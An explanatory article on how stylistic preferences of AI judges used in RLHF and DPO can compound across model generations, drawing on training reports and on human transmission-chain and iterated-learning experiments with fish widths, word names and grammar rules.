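# How stylistic biases amplify when each model generation grades the next

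## How one model generation comes to grade the next

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it to answer questions in a second phase called post-training. Post-training requires a large number of judgments about which answers are good. People made these judgments at first, but language models now make a large share of them. A model that scores or compares answers in this way is called a judge.

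A judge may score a long answer above a short one with the same content, or favour bulleted lists or a certain turn of phrase. A stylistic bias is a preference for a surface feature beyond what the feature adds to the answer. Training pushes the new model toward whatever the judge rewards, so the new model's own writing may pick up the bias. The new model, or a closely related one, may then judge its successor. Each model in this sequence is one model generation. Similarly, when people learn from the output of earlier learners, the material tends to drift toward what the learners expected beforehand.

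### The training loop

Most of current practice descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means training by trial and score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the repeated form of the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The current model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A judge, human or machine, marks the better one. The two answers and the label make up a preference pair.
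3. Developers train a reward model on the pairs. This is a second network that gives any single answer a number, higher for the kind of answer that the labels favour.
4. They train the language model to write answers that get high numbers.
5. The resulting model returns to step 1 and writes the next batch.

Some developers skip step 3 and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one.

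In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a reward model replaced human labellers at step 2. It had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and graded the output of a 410-million-parameter model over four rounds. The reward model stayed fixed throughout. For each generation to grade the next, the model that comes out of step 4, or a relative of it, must also become the grader at step 2 for a later model.

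### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and well-documented example of machine labelling at step 2. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They showed a "feedback model" a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the researchers trained a single reward model on both sets.

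In one variant from that work, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, and its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers kept every label between 40 and 60 percent. Too much training also produced boilerplate, such as telling people who had sent hostile prompts that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This phrase is a tic, meaning a phrase that a model uses far more often than comparable human writers do, and it appeared in the first large trial of the method. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

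### Where judges act now

A judge can influence training at four points: it can label preference pairs, score answers during reinforcement learning, filter the text used to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), and help developers decide which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents in unusual detail which models graded which data. In the version of the pipeline that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses, the preference data has three parts, two of which were labelled in very different ways. For 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected answers from the responses of 23 open models. For another 125,000, a fixed rule marked the answer from Qwen3-32B as better than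 the answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, without anyone comparing the two. The rule saves the work of judging each pair and is sensible, since the larger model is usually better, but the labels then reflect every stylistic difference between the two models as well as the difference in ability.

Qwen3-32B is used again during reinforcement learning, this time as a judge in the full sense. It reads answers to open-ended chat prompts and scores them from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Chat prompts make up only about a fifth of the reinforcement learning set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The rest are mathematics, code and precise instructions, which a program can check, so the judgment there comes from outside the chain of models.

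Filtering leaves less evidence of the judge's influence. Typically a judge checks recorded attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and only the attempts that pass go into the fine-tuning data. Olmo 3's developers instead filtered much of their code by running it against tests, although GPT-4.1 had written many of the tests. They chose checkpoints using a suite of benchmarks and some informal "vibe-test" questions. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's. The developers didn't rely on that score alone. A longer training run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered its AlpacaEval score by 5 points but improved its mathematics and instruction-following, and they released the result.

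Other laboratories have moved the judge closer to the model it grades. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model in training scores attempts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering, with only a small set of human annotations. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller judge trained on scores and explanations that a strong model wrote for a set of research reports. The judge learned to reproduce the strong model's scoring logic and even its style of explanation, then supplied most of the reward for a research agent. The strong model's preferences could therefore reach the agent through the smaller judge.

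When Anthropic introduced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces several kinds of training data, including responses and "rankings of possible responses", and that all of these can train future versions of Claude. One generation's rankings can therefore help train the next. The announcement leaves out which version ranked answers for which, how many rankings there were, and how much they counted relative to other signals.

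Companies mostly don't disclose which models graded the training answers of the models that now serve as judges. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the set of companies, but most of the companies scored in both years went down. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The indicators cover sources of synthetic data and the models from which a new model derives, but none specifically covers which model judged the training answers, so a company could score full marks without naming its judges. Even the Olmo 3 record names only the model's own judges, not the models that graded those judges in training. Olmo 3's judges came from OpenAI and from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, and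 the index places Alibaba among the influential open developers that remain relatively opaque.

### From choices to rewards

We can calculate how much a judge's mild stylistic preference matters, at least in an idealised case, using the mathematics of steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 has to turn choices into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which links the chance that answer A beats answer B to the difference between their rewards:

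P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) is the reward of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. The probability that one answer beats the other depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. The answer with the higher reward wins 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, and 88 percent when it is 2. Training a reward model means looking for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

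Now take a judge that sees two equally good answers and picks the one with a bulleted list six times out of ten. The odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5, and the matching gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The label carries no record of the reason for the choice, so a list earns its 0.41 points exactly as a better argument would. (The 60 percent ceiling that Bai and colleagues put on their labels amounts to the same number. No single comparison could ask for a gap above 0.41.)

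### From rewards to habits

In step 4 the developers want higher rewards, but they don't want the model to wander off into strange text that happens to score well. The standard remedy is to charge for movement. The quantity that training tries to raise is then

R(y) − β × log(new(y) / old(y))

where y is an answer, old(y) is the probability that the model gave to that answer before this round of training, and new(y) is the probability it gives now. The logarithm measures how much more likely the answer has become. β (beta) is the price of each unit of change. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

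The best possible model under this rule has a simple form, and a short argument leads to it. Suppose one answer had a higher value of the quantity above than another answer had. Then shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the average. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the quantity must be equal for every answer. Setting it to a constant and solving for new(y) gives

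new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

with Z a number, the same for all answers to a given prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: the trained model's probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Training reweights what the model already did. A high reward multiplies an answer's share, and a small β makes the multiplier larger.

Suppose the model uses a list in 20 percent of its answers, and lists bring the extra 0.41 points with everything else equal. If β is 1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.5 and the share goes from 20 to 27 percent. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58 and the share goes to 94 percent. The judge has the same six-in-ten preference in both cases, so whether the change is large enough to notice depends on β, a setting that has nothing to do with lists.

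DPO uses the same result. Solving the formula for R(y) and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z and gives an expression in the language model's own probabilities, which developers can fit directly to the labels. In theory, then, omitting the reward model does not change the multiplier.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so the formula shouldn't be read as a forecast. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, at which a bonus of 0.41 would multiply the odds by a number with more than 1,700 digits. Their runs stopped after 6,000 steps, long before the odds had shifted that far. *Olmo 3* reports removing the penalty from reinforcement learning altogether, which it calls common practice, and seeing no over-optimisation as a result. In runs like these, the length of training and the limits on each update restrict how far the model moves, as β does in the formula. It is safest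 to treat β as a stand-in for how strongly training optimises the model.

### Two routes for style

An older model can shape a newer one by writing synthetic data as well as by judging. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify these as the two basic uses of language models in preparing training data. They also distinguish three ways the writer and the judge may be related: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family. These relationships matter because judges tend to favour writing by related models.

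In the text route, a new model trains on text that an older model wrote, and it can pick up the older model's style, including its punctuation. Olmo 3 learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, among others. Its developers removed examples that mentioned other model makers, but this doesn't remove the style of the older models. DeepSeek-V4 goes further and trains a single student to match the word-by-word probabilities of more than ten teacher models, though these teachers are specialists from the same project rather than an earlier generation.

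The judgment route is narrower than the text route. A label on a pair of answers records only which one won, and when a judge scores the new model during reinforcement learning, the model usually writes the answers itself. In the formula above, reward multiplies the old probability, so a phrase with zero probability stays at zero. A judge can therefore only promote phrases the model already produces, however rarely, whereas training on text can introduce new ones.

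Olmo 3 reports that training the model to imitate more of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the same kind of text and much weaker answers improved it. The comparison taught the model something useful that further imitation did not, and there is no obvious reason why this should hold for ability and never for style.

In practice the routes reinforce each other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent goblin metaphors to a reward signal for a playful personality. The reward made the word more frequent. Some of the resulting answers then went into fine-tuning data, so the model also learned the preference from text and became even more likely to use the word.

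### Does a small preference stay small?

The list example extends to several generations, with β at 1 and a judge whose six-in-ten preference for lists stays fixed. If every generation starts afresh from a model that uses lists 20 percent of the time, every generation ends at 27 percent. If each generation starts where the previous one stopped, the share compounds, with each increase building on the one before, and goes to 27 percent, then 36, 46 and 56. If the judge is itself the latest model, and favors lists more as it writes more of them, the bonus for lists also grows and the share rises faster.

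Human labels, checkable answers and length penalties can slow or reverse the growth of a stylistic bias, which is known as damping. A judge's preferences might also shift, so that lists become less common and another habit replaces them. Real chains of models mix these cases. For example, a laboratory may train a new model from scratch on fresh text, fine-tune it on an older model's answers and then use a third model to grade it. Whether a small preference stays small therefore depends on each generation's starting point and on whether the judge's preferences change with its own writing.

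## Why human transmission chains drift toward what the learners expect

A preference can also grow in a chain where nobody judges anything. In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which one person saw a picture or read a story and reconstructed it from memory. The next person received that reconstruction as if it were the original and did the same, and so on. A series like this, in which each participant reproduces or learns from what the previous one produced, is called a transmission chain.

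Xu and Griffiths (2010) recount two of Bartlett's cases in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. As English-speaking participants passed along a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", they left out many of its supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar from English life. Other participants copied an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl, and by the end of the chain it had become a cat. Bartlett concluded that cultural expectations influence what people remember, and that a chain exaggerates the effect.

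His experiments couldn't establish this because he didn't separately measure what his participants expected. If the owl had turned into a dog, he could have explained that by their expectations too.

### Fish of a known width

Xu and Griffiths avoided the problem by giving people an expectation first. They told students that they would be working at a fish farm and trained them to tell farm fish from ocean fish by width. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. This training let the experimenters choose each group's prior, which is what a learner expects before seeing any data.

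Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish on the screen until the widths seemed to match. The first student in each group saw 120 widths spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm. Every later student saw the widths the previous one had produced, for 18 students in a row.

A half-second glimpse is unreliable, so a sensible guess falls somewhere between the width a person saw and the width that is typical. If both the widths and the errors follow bell curves, the best guess is

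λ × (width seen) + (1 − λ) × (average width expected)

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the glimpse is more reliable. This makes any one person's memory more accurate. In a chain, however, every person applies the same correction to an already corrected width, and the distance from the expected average shrinks by a factor of λ each time. In the experiment λ was about 0.66. At that rate only an eighth of the original distance remains after five people.

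The first students in the two groups produced almost the same average width, 4.22 and 4.21 cm. The eighteenth students averaged 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The groups separated in the direction of their training, as the theory predicts, but both ended well below the averages they had learned.

Xu and Griffiths suspected that people had brought their own expectations about fish. Chains they ran without any training settled at 3.54 cm, so they proposed that the trained students had worked from a compromise between the lessons and this expectation. That fits the group with wide fish, whose 3.68 cm lies between 3.54 and 4.72, but not the other group, whose 3.20 cm lies below both 3.54 and 3.66.

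A slight tendency to draw every fish too thin could account for part of the difference. Xu and Griffiths argued against a simple downward bias because chains that started from very thin fish moved up. But a constant error would only lower the level at which a chain settles, so chains that started below that level would still move up. With λ at 0.66, drawing each fish 0.1 cm too thin would lower the level by 0.1/0.34, or about 0.3 cm. The accumulated error would therefore reach about three times the error made at each step and then stop growing.

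Another of their experiments tested whether chains reduce everything to one average. Students learned that red fish averaged 3.66 cm and blue fish 4.72 cm, then repeatedly reproduced their own earlier answers. When the fish appeared in colour, the widths stayed in two clusters for 34 of 35 students. When the fish appeared in grey, 18 of 34 students still produced two clusters. The grey result is weaker evidence, but it suggests a chain can move toward the whole spread of what people expect, including more than one typical value.

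### The convergence theorem

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a general version of this result in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain infers a rule from the previous learner's output. The rule might be a grammar, a category or the meaning of a word.

All learners share a prior P(h), the probability they give to each hypothesis h about the rule. A learner sees data d and updates by Bayes' rule:

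P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(d|h) is the chance of seeing these data if h is true, and P(d) is that chance averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. P(h|d) is the posterior, the probability of h given the data. The learner samples a rule from the posterior, so a learner who is 70 percent sure of a rule adopts it 70 percent of the time. The learner then uses the adopted rule to produce data for the next person.

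Each learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's hypothesis. This makes the sequence of hypotheses a Markov chain, and the question is how often each hypothesis turns up in the long run.

Suppose that at some point a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data this learner produces then have probability P(d), the same quantity that appears in Bayes' rule. Adding up over all possible data, the next learner adopts h with probability

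Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = Σ P(d|h) × P(h) = P(h) × Σ P(d|h) = P(h)

The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. By a standard result about Markov chains, if learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, the prior is the only distribution that reproduces itself, and the chain approaches it from every starting point.

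The data the first learner saw therefore has no effect in the long run. A single chain can keep switching between hypotheses instead of settling on the favourite. With a 60 to 40 prior, it spends 60 percent of its time on the favourite and 40 percent on the other.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, each with a single word. For half of the objects a learner meets, the word applies in one language but not the other, and for the rest the two languages are the same. Each learner sees one object and whether the previous speaker used the word for it. Speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time, and learners initially give language 1 a 60 percent probability.

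Half the time, the object is one on which the languages agree. The learner finds out nothing and stays at 60 percent. Otherwise the response fits only one of the languages, and the learner's confidence in language 1 goes to 97 percent or falls to 7 percent. If the previous speaker used language 2, the chance that the learner picks language 1 is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.475 × 0.07 + 0.025 × 0.97 = 0.36

The last two terms cover a correct response and a mistaken one. The same sum for a previous speaker of language 1 gives 0.76. Repeating the calculation shows how quickly the starting point stops mattering:

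| Learner | Chance of language 1 if the first speaker used language 1 | Chance of language 1 if the first speaker used language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 4 | 61% | 58% |
| Long run | 60% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, language 1 gains 36 points, then 14, then 6, then 2. The gains shrink rather than compound, so language 1 is drifting toward a fixed level. This result depends on every learner having the same prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the method to language models, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

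### When learners pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner who is 60 percent sure of language 1 might reasonably choose it every time. Such a learner is called a maximiser, and choosing this way is enough to change the outcome.

In the two-language example, a maximiser who sees a response that fits only one language picks that language, and one who learns nothing from the response always picks language 1. If the first speaker used language 2, the chance of language 1 is now 53 percent for the first learner, then 76, 87 and 92 percent for the next three. It levels off at 95 percent, although the learners' preference for language 1 was only 60 percent.

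The strength of the preference hardly matters here. Any prior from just over 50 percent to just under 95 percent leads to the same 95 percent, because the prior only breaks ties, which a weak preference does as well as a strong one. A bias too small to notice in one learner can therefore end up in nearly all of the output.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths showed the same effect for regularity in grammar in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (2006). In their model, a language puts each of four meanings into one of four classes, much as verbs fall into conjugations. Of the 256 possible languages, four are fully regular, with all the meanings in one class. They gave learners a mild preference for regularity by making each fully regular language 1.7 times as probable as one in which every meaning had its own class. Together, the four regular languages had 2.3 percent of the prior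 probability.

When the learners were maximisers who each saw ten examples, the four regular languages took 58 percent of the long-run total. Samplers would have left the share of those languages at 2.3 percent. Some bias was still necessary, because a completely even prior produced no preference.

Convergence to the prior and amplification beyond it therefore support different inferences. If people sample, the mix of languages at the end of a chain shows how strong their bias was. If they maximise, the mix may show little more than the bias's direction, because either a strong or a weak expectation could produce near-universal regularity.

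Maximising does not always strengthen a bias. Suppose the two tiny languages agree on only a tenth of the objects and learners start with a 90 percent prior for language 1. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, maximisers then end at 76 percent for language 1, below their prior. Most observations now distinguish the two languages, so the prior rarely decides which one a learner picks. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) likewise concludes that weak biases can have strong effects on a language but that the relationship is not straightforward.

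It is unclear whether people are better described as samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish note that people often match their choices to the probabilities, as samplers do, and that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, can count as a form of maximising. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which similar dynamics appeared in non-Bayesian learners that used gradient-based methods. Imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction seems to be enough for some drift, though not for the exact equality with the prior that the theorem gives.

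### Two tests with people

The two researchers who proved the theorem worked with colleagues to test it on a task where earlier studies had measured people's expectations. People learn how one quantity depends on another most easily when the two rise together in a straight line.

The experiment placed 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars and guessed the height of the vertical bar that matched each one, with feedback on 50 training examples. The student then answered 50 test items without feedback, and those answers became the next student's training examples. The first student's training examples in each chain followed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairings.

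Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three ended with a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the ninth student. Even random pairings turned into lines. All eight chains that began with a falling line passed it on at least once, and two kept it to the end.

The exceptions fit the theorem, which predicts that less favoured rules will sometimes appear. But 32 chains are too few to measure how often, so the experiment can't distinguish convergence to the prior from moderate amplification. It does show that chains with very different starting points moved toward a preference the learners were already known to have, which Bartlett's experiments could not show.

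Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied a bias that is hard to see in one person. When an object has two competing names, learners might repeat the names in the proportions they heard, or they might regularise, using the more common name even more often than they heard it. In an earlier study of a similar task, people had mostly matched the proportions.

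The model in the paper explains why a single test could miss a bias. If a learner hears a name x times out of N, the estimate of how often to use it is

(x + α/2) / (N + α)

The prior works like α extra observations, split evenly between the names. A small α describes a learner who expects one name to dominate, and a large α describes one who expects an even mix. If a learner hears a name 70 times out of 100, the estimate is 70 percent with α at 0.2 and 68 percent with α at 10, so an experimenter would struggle to tell these learners apart.

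If the learners sample and α is 0.2, one name eventually accounts for more than 90 percent of uses in about four out of five chains. If α is 10, both names usually stay in use in similar proportions.

Reali and Griffiths ran three experiments in which people learned names for objects, and one person's answers set how often the next person saw each name. The first generation's answers revealed no bias toward regularity, but after a few generations the bias was very clear.

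Even people who had no preference and copied the proportions faithfully would eventually lose one of the names by chance, because a name that drops out of a small sample doesn't come back. Reali and Griffiths show that one version of their model is mathematically the same as a standard model of genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. If two names start out equally common and each generation has ten observations, chance removes one after about 14 generations on average. Regularity that appears much sooner is better evidence of a bias.

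### How much each learner passes on

Researchers call the limited amount of data that passes between generations the bottleneck. For samplers, its size determines how fast the chain moves but not where it ends up.

In the naming model, the average distance from an even mix shrinks by a factor of N/(N + α) in each generation. With α = 2 and N = 10 observations per learner, half the distance is gone after about four generations. With 100 observations this takes 35 generations, and with 1,000 it takes almost 350. More data makes each copy more accurate, but each copy still shifts slightly toward the prior. Noise speeds up the drift because learners rely more on the prior when the data are less reliable.

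The starting information can disappear quickly even when there are many hypotheses. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a result for a simple model of language evolution in which every learner gets the same amount of training. With n possible languages, the learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds proportional to log n × log log n. For a million languages, that product is only about 36.

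For maximisers, the bottleneck also affects the long-run mix of languages. When Dowman and colleagues kept the prior the same but cut the number of examples from ten to six, the long-run share of the four fully regular languages rose from 58 to 70 percent. With three examples, it reached 84 percent.

Gaps in the data explain much of the rise. Ten random examples leave out at least one of the four meanings 22 percent of the time, and six examples do so 62 percent of the time. Three examples can't cover all four, so every learner has to guess. A maximiser fills each gap with whatever the prior favours, however slightly. One example is enough for a regular pattern to survive, but an exception is lost unless the learner sees that very exception. In a version of the model where some meanings came up more often, the common ones were more likely to stay irregular. The same is true in English, where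 the ten most frequent verbs all have irregular past tenses.

### When the learners differ

All of these results assume that everyone in the chain has the same prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption in *When extremists win*. In their simulations, mixed chains usually shifted toward the people with the strongest biases instead of settling at the average of their members' priors.

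In one simulation, learners heard ten sentences, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences of their own. Half of them had a mild expectation that the rule would apply, in 67 percent of sentences on average. The other half had a strong expectation that it would rarely apply, in 9 percent on average. The two expectations average 38 percent, but the chain settled at 27 percent.

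The reason is that the two groups gave way by different amounts. The mild learners' prior counted for as much as 3 sentences, against the 10 they heard, so they moved what they heard 3/13 of the way toward their own expectation. The strong learners' prior counted for 11 sentences, and they moved it 11/21 of the way. Weighting each group's expectation by these fractions gives

(3/13 × 0.67 + 11/21 × 0.09) / (3/13 + 11/21) = 0.27

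which matches the simulation. Inside the mixed chain, the mild learners used the rule 36 percent of the time, far below the 67 percent they would have reached on their own. The strong learners went from 9 to only 17.5 percent.

A small minority can influence a chain if its expectations are strong enough. Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95 percent of learners had no preference about the rule and 5 percent were almost certain that it held. The chain followed the rule almost 80 percent of the time. When the learners were maximisers, nearly everyone followed it by the hundredth generation.

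Passing on more data slows the drift when all learners share the same prior, but it gives the most biased learners a larger share of the influence when priors differ. By the formula above, the 5 percent minority would bring the chain to 61 percent if each learner passed on 10 sentences, and to 78 percent if each passed on 100. This is because people with weak priors adapt almost completely to a large sample, while people with very strong priors still resist it.

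Learners with strong views don't always shift the average. Navarro and colleagues also tested populations in which every learner had a different prior, using six combinations of opinion and confidence distributions. The average moved noticeably in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and opinions were skewed to one side. In the other five, the extremes cancelled out. In all six, learners expressed a narrower range of beliefs than they had started with.

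A chain can also overshoot when its members agree but misjudge where their information comes from. In another simulation, twelve jurors who had heard the same trial each favoured the plaintiff with 60 percent probability. Each juror saw the previous juror's vote and treated it as new evidence that was right 90 percent of the time. In the long run, 67 percent of votes went to the plaintiff, and the jury usually voted as a block. These jurors were samplers, but they counted the same trial twice, which violates the theorem's assumption that learners know how their data arose.

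To test mixed chains with real answers, Navarro and colleagues asked Australian students and American online workers who would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. Each of the 320 participants first got a tip from a hypothetical friend who followed politics closely but had been drinking. The Americans took the friend's advice 60 percent of the time. The Australians mostly ignored it, and 58 percent chose Malcolm Turnbull, the sitting prime minister.

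The researchers then simulated chains by using each recorded answer as the tip for the next. In all-American chains, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, with 42 percent. Once 10 to 20 percent of the members were Australian, it was Turnbull. In this case the confident minority also knew more, but a minority equally sure of a wrong answer would have moved the chain just as far.

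## The case that model biases compound from generation to generation

The theorem about chains of people assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior. Real people rarely meet that assumption, but two copies of one language model with the same instructions do. The argument that biases compound starts from this shared prior. Each model learns partly from what its predecessor wrote or approved, so a slight preference pushes every generation in the same direction, and people won't correct it if they haven't noticed it.

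*On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) made an early version of the argument about word choice, tone and the flow of writing. Ren, Guo and colleagues present the most developed theory in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (NeurIPS 2024).

### Imitation, interaction and transmission

Ren and colleagues describe a model's behaviour as a hypothesis, meaning any rule that connects prompts to answers. The rule can be explicit, such as a statement about which object switches on a light, or implicit, such as a level of conciseness or a liking for rhyme. Every generation starts from the same prior and goes through three phases:

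1. Imitation: the new model receives examples that its predecessor produced and updates its prior by Bayes' rule.
2. Interaction: the model uses what it has learned on a task, and feedback from people, from another model or from the environment rules out the hypotheses that fail.
3. Transmission: the model takes the most probable hypothesis that remains and produces examples from it for the next generation.

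The human chains described so far had no second phase. To show its effect, Ren and colleagues simulated learners who had to name a blue circle, a blue box, a red circle and a red box. The learners preferred naming systems with a short description. Without a task, the chains settled on the shortest system, which is useless because it gives every object the same name. In other simulations, the learners also played a game in which a partner had to identify the object from its name. Feedback from the game ruled out ambiguous systems, and the learners' prior preference for short descriptions then favoured a regular system, with one part of the name for colour and another for shape.

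### Why the favourite wins

According to a theorem by Ren and colleagues, after enough generations the model puts all its probability on one hypothesis. On the poster for their paper, they identify it as the hypothesis with the highest prior among those the feedback permits. The formal theorem is a little weaker, since it also allows the model to settle at a local peak of the prior.

The published proof adapts a standard one from statistics, but a simpler argument gives the main idea. Suppose a learner receives m examples from a predecessor that used hypothesis g. A learner that wants the most probable hypothesis scores each candidate h by adding the log of its prior to the log probability of the examples. Averaged over the examples that g would produce, and leaving out a constant, the score is

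log P(h) − m × D(g, h)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a single example. It is zero if h and g are the same and positive if they predict different examples. Keeping g therefore scores log P(g), and the learner switches only if

log P(h) − log P(g) > m × D(g, h)

The right-hand side is never negative, so every switch leads to a hypothesis with a higher prior. On average, the prior of the chain's current hypothesis never decreases.

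Amplification can also stall. Suppose the predecessor uses lists in 50 percent of its answers, and the prior makes a rate of 60 percent one and a half times as probable. The left-hand side is then 0.405 and D is 0.0204, so the learner switches if it gets at most 19 examples and otherwise keeps the old rate. Ren and colleagues likewise note that too many examples slow the amplification. With very few examples, chance sometimes moves a learner back away from what the prior favours, which is why the maximisers in the two-language example levelled off at 95 percent. The theorem is therefore better read as describing a strong tendency than a guaranteed outcome.

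Applying it to language models requires one more assumption. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights (its internal numbers) stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Ren and colleagues assume that this approximates Bayesian inference. They argue that a model with enough examples from a copy of itself acts as a maximiser, behaving as if it had chosen the likeliest hypothesis and then written from it.

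### A planted bias and a natural one

Their first experiment used a puzzle with five objects and a light. Each object either turns the light on, leaves it off or has an undetermined effect, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. A model saw some examples, guessed the rule and used its guess to write new examples for the next generation. The researchers ran this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. They could read off the probability a model gave to each rule, and over the generations nearly all the probability moved to a single rule.

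To control the prior, as the fish-farm lessons had done with people, the researchers renamed the fifth object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The sentence is irrelevant to the puzzle, but it makes "screen: off" a more likely guess. They tried six wordings of different strength. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the probability that the screen was off rose to nearly 1 in five of the six chains. Stronger evidence slowed the drift.

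They then added feedback. The first generation got eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, one with the screen off and one without. In some chains, the model checked its own guess against the eight examples. In others, a program did the checking. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the planted bias:

| Model | No feedback | Model checks itself | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
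| GPT-3.5, older version | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | not run | 30% |

The program made the models more accurate. Without feedback, the final rules explained between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight examples on average, and with the program they explained between 6.5 and 7.7. But it didn't reduce the planted bias in any of the four models, because a rule with the screen off passed every check. This is perhaps the best argument that stylistic biases compound. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives the same mark with or without a bulleted list, so accurate feedback can correct the content of answers for many generations without changing their style. The self-checks had mixed effects. The experiment covered only ten target rules, so the individual percentages are rough.

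The second experiment tested for a bias the models already had. Each model invented acronyms and the words they stood for, such as "IL" for "infinite loop". A chain began with 20 examples, and each generation wrote 20 more after seeing the previous generation's 20. Ren and colleagues counted an acronym as easy if it was itself one of the 60,000 most common words in English. They expected a drift toward easy acronyms because language models tend to prefer common words.

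In the main results, chains that started with 20 to 50 percent easy acronyms ended with 93 to 98 percent, while the chain that started with 10 percent reached only 44 percent. The poster describes the natural bias as one toward words that are both common and short. When the researchers passed on only hard acronyms, the final share of easy ones was between 22 and 50 percent. Their figures show the share falling below its starting level in only one of five chains, although they write that the filter had this effect in general. The filter limited the bias but did not reverse it, and the researchers had to know which bias to filter for.

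### When the weights change

So far the models had learned only from their prompts. In a third experiment, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Meta, with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The answers grew much longer than those of a model trained with RLHF only once. Instructing the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but a very strict instruction to favor brevity made the answers less helpful.

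The poster goes further and states that weight updates such as DPO amplify the prior's bias more than prompting does. The paper doesn't test this directly, since it compares repeated DPO with ordinary fine-tuning and with one round of RLHF, on a different task from the prompt experiments. There are reasons to expect it, though. DPO lowers the probability of losing answers, and that probability can shift to the answers the model already found most likely. Each round also starts from the previous round's weights. In the theorem the prior stays fixed, so a bias can only grow to a limit set by the prior. If training also changes the prior, that limit can move, which fits the word "compounding" better.

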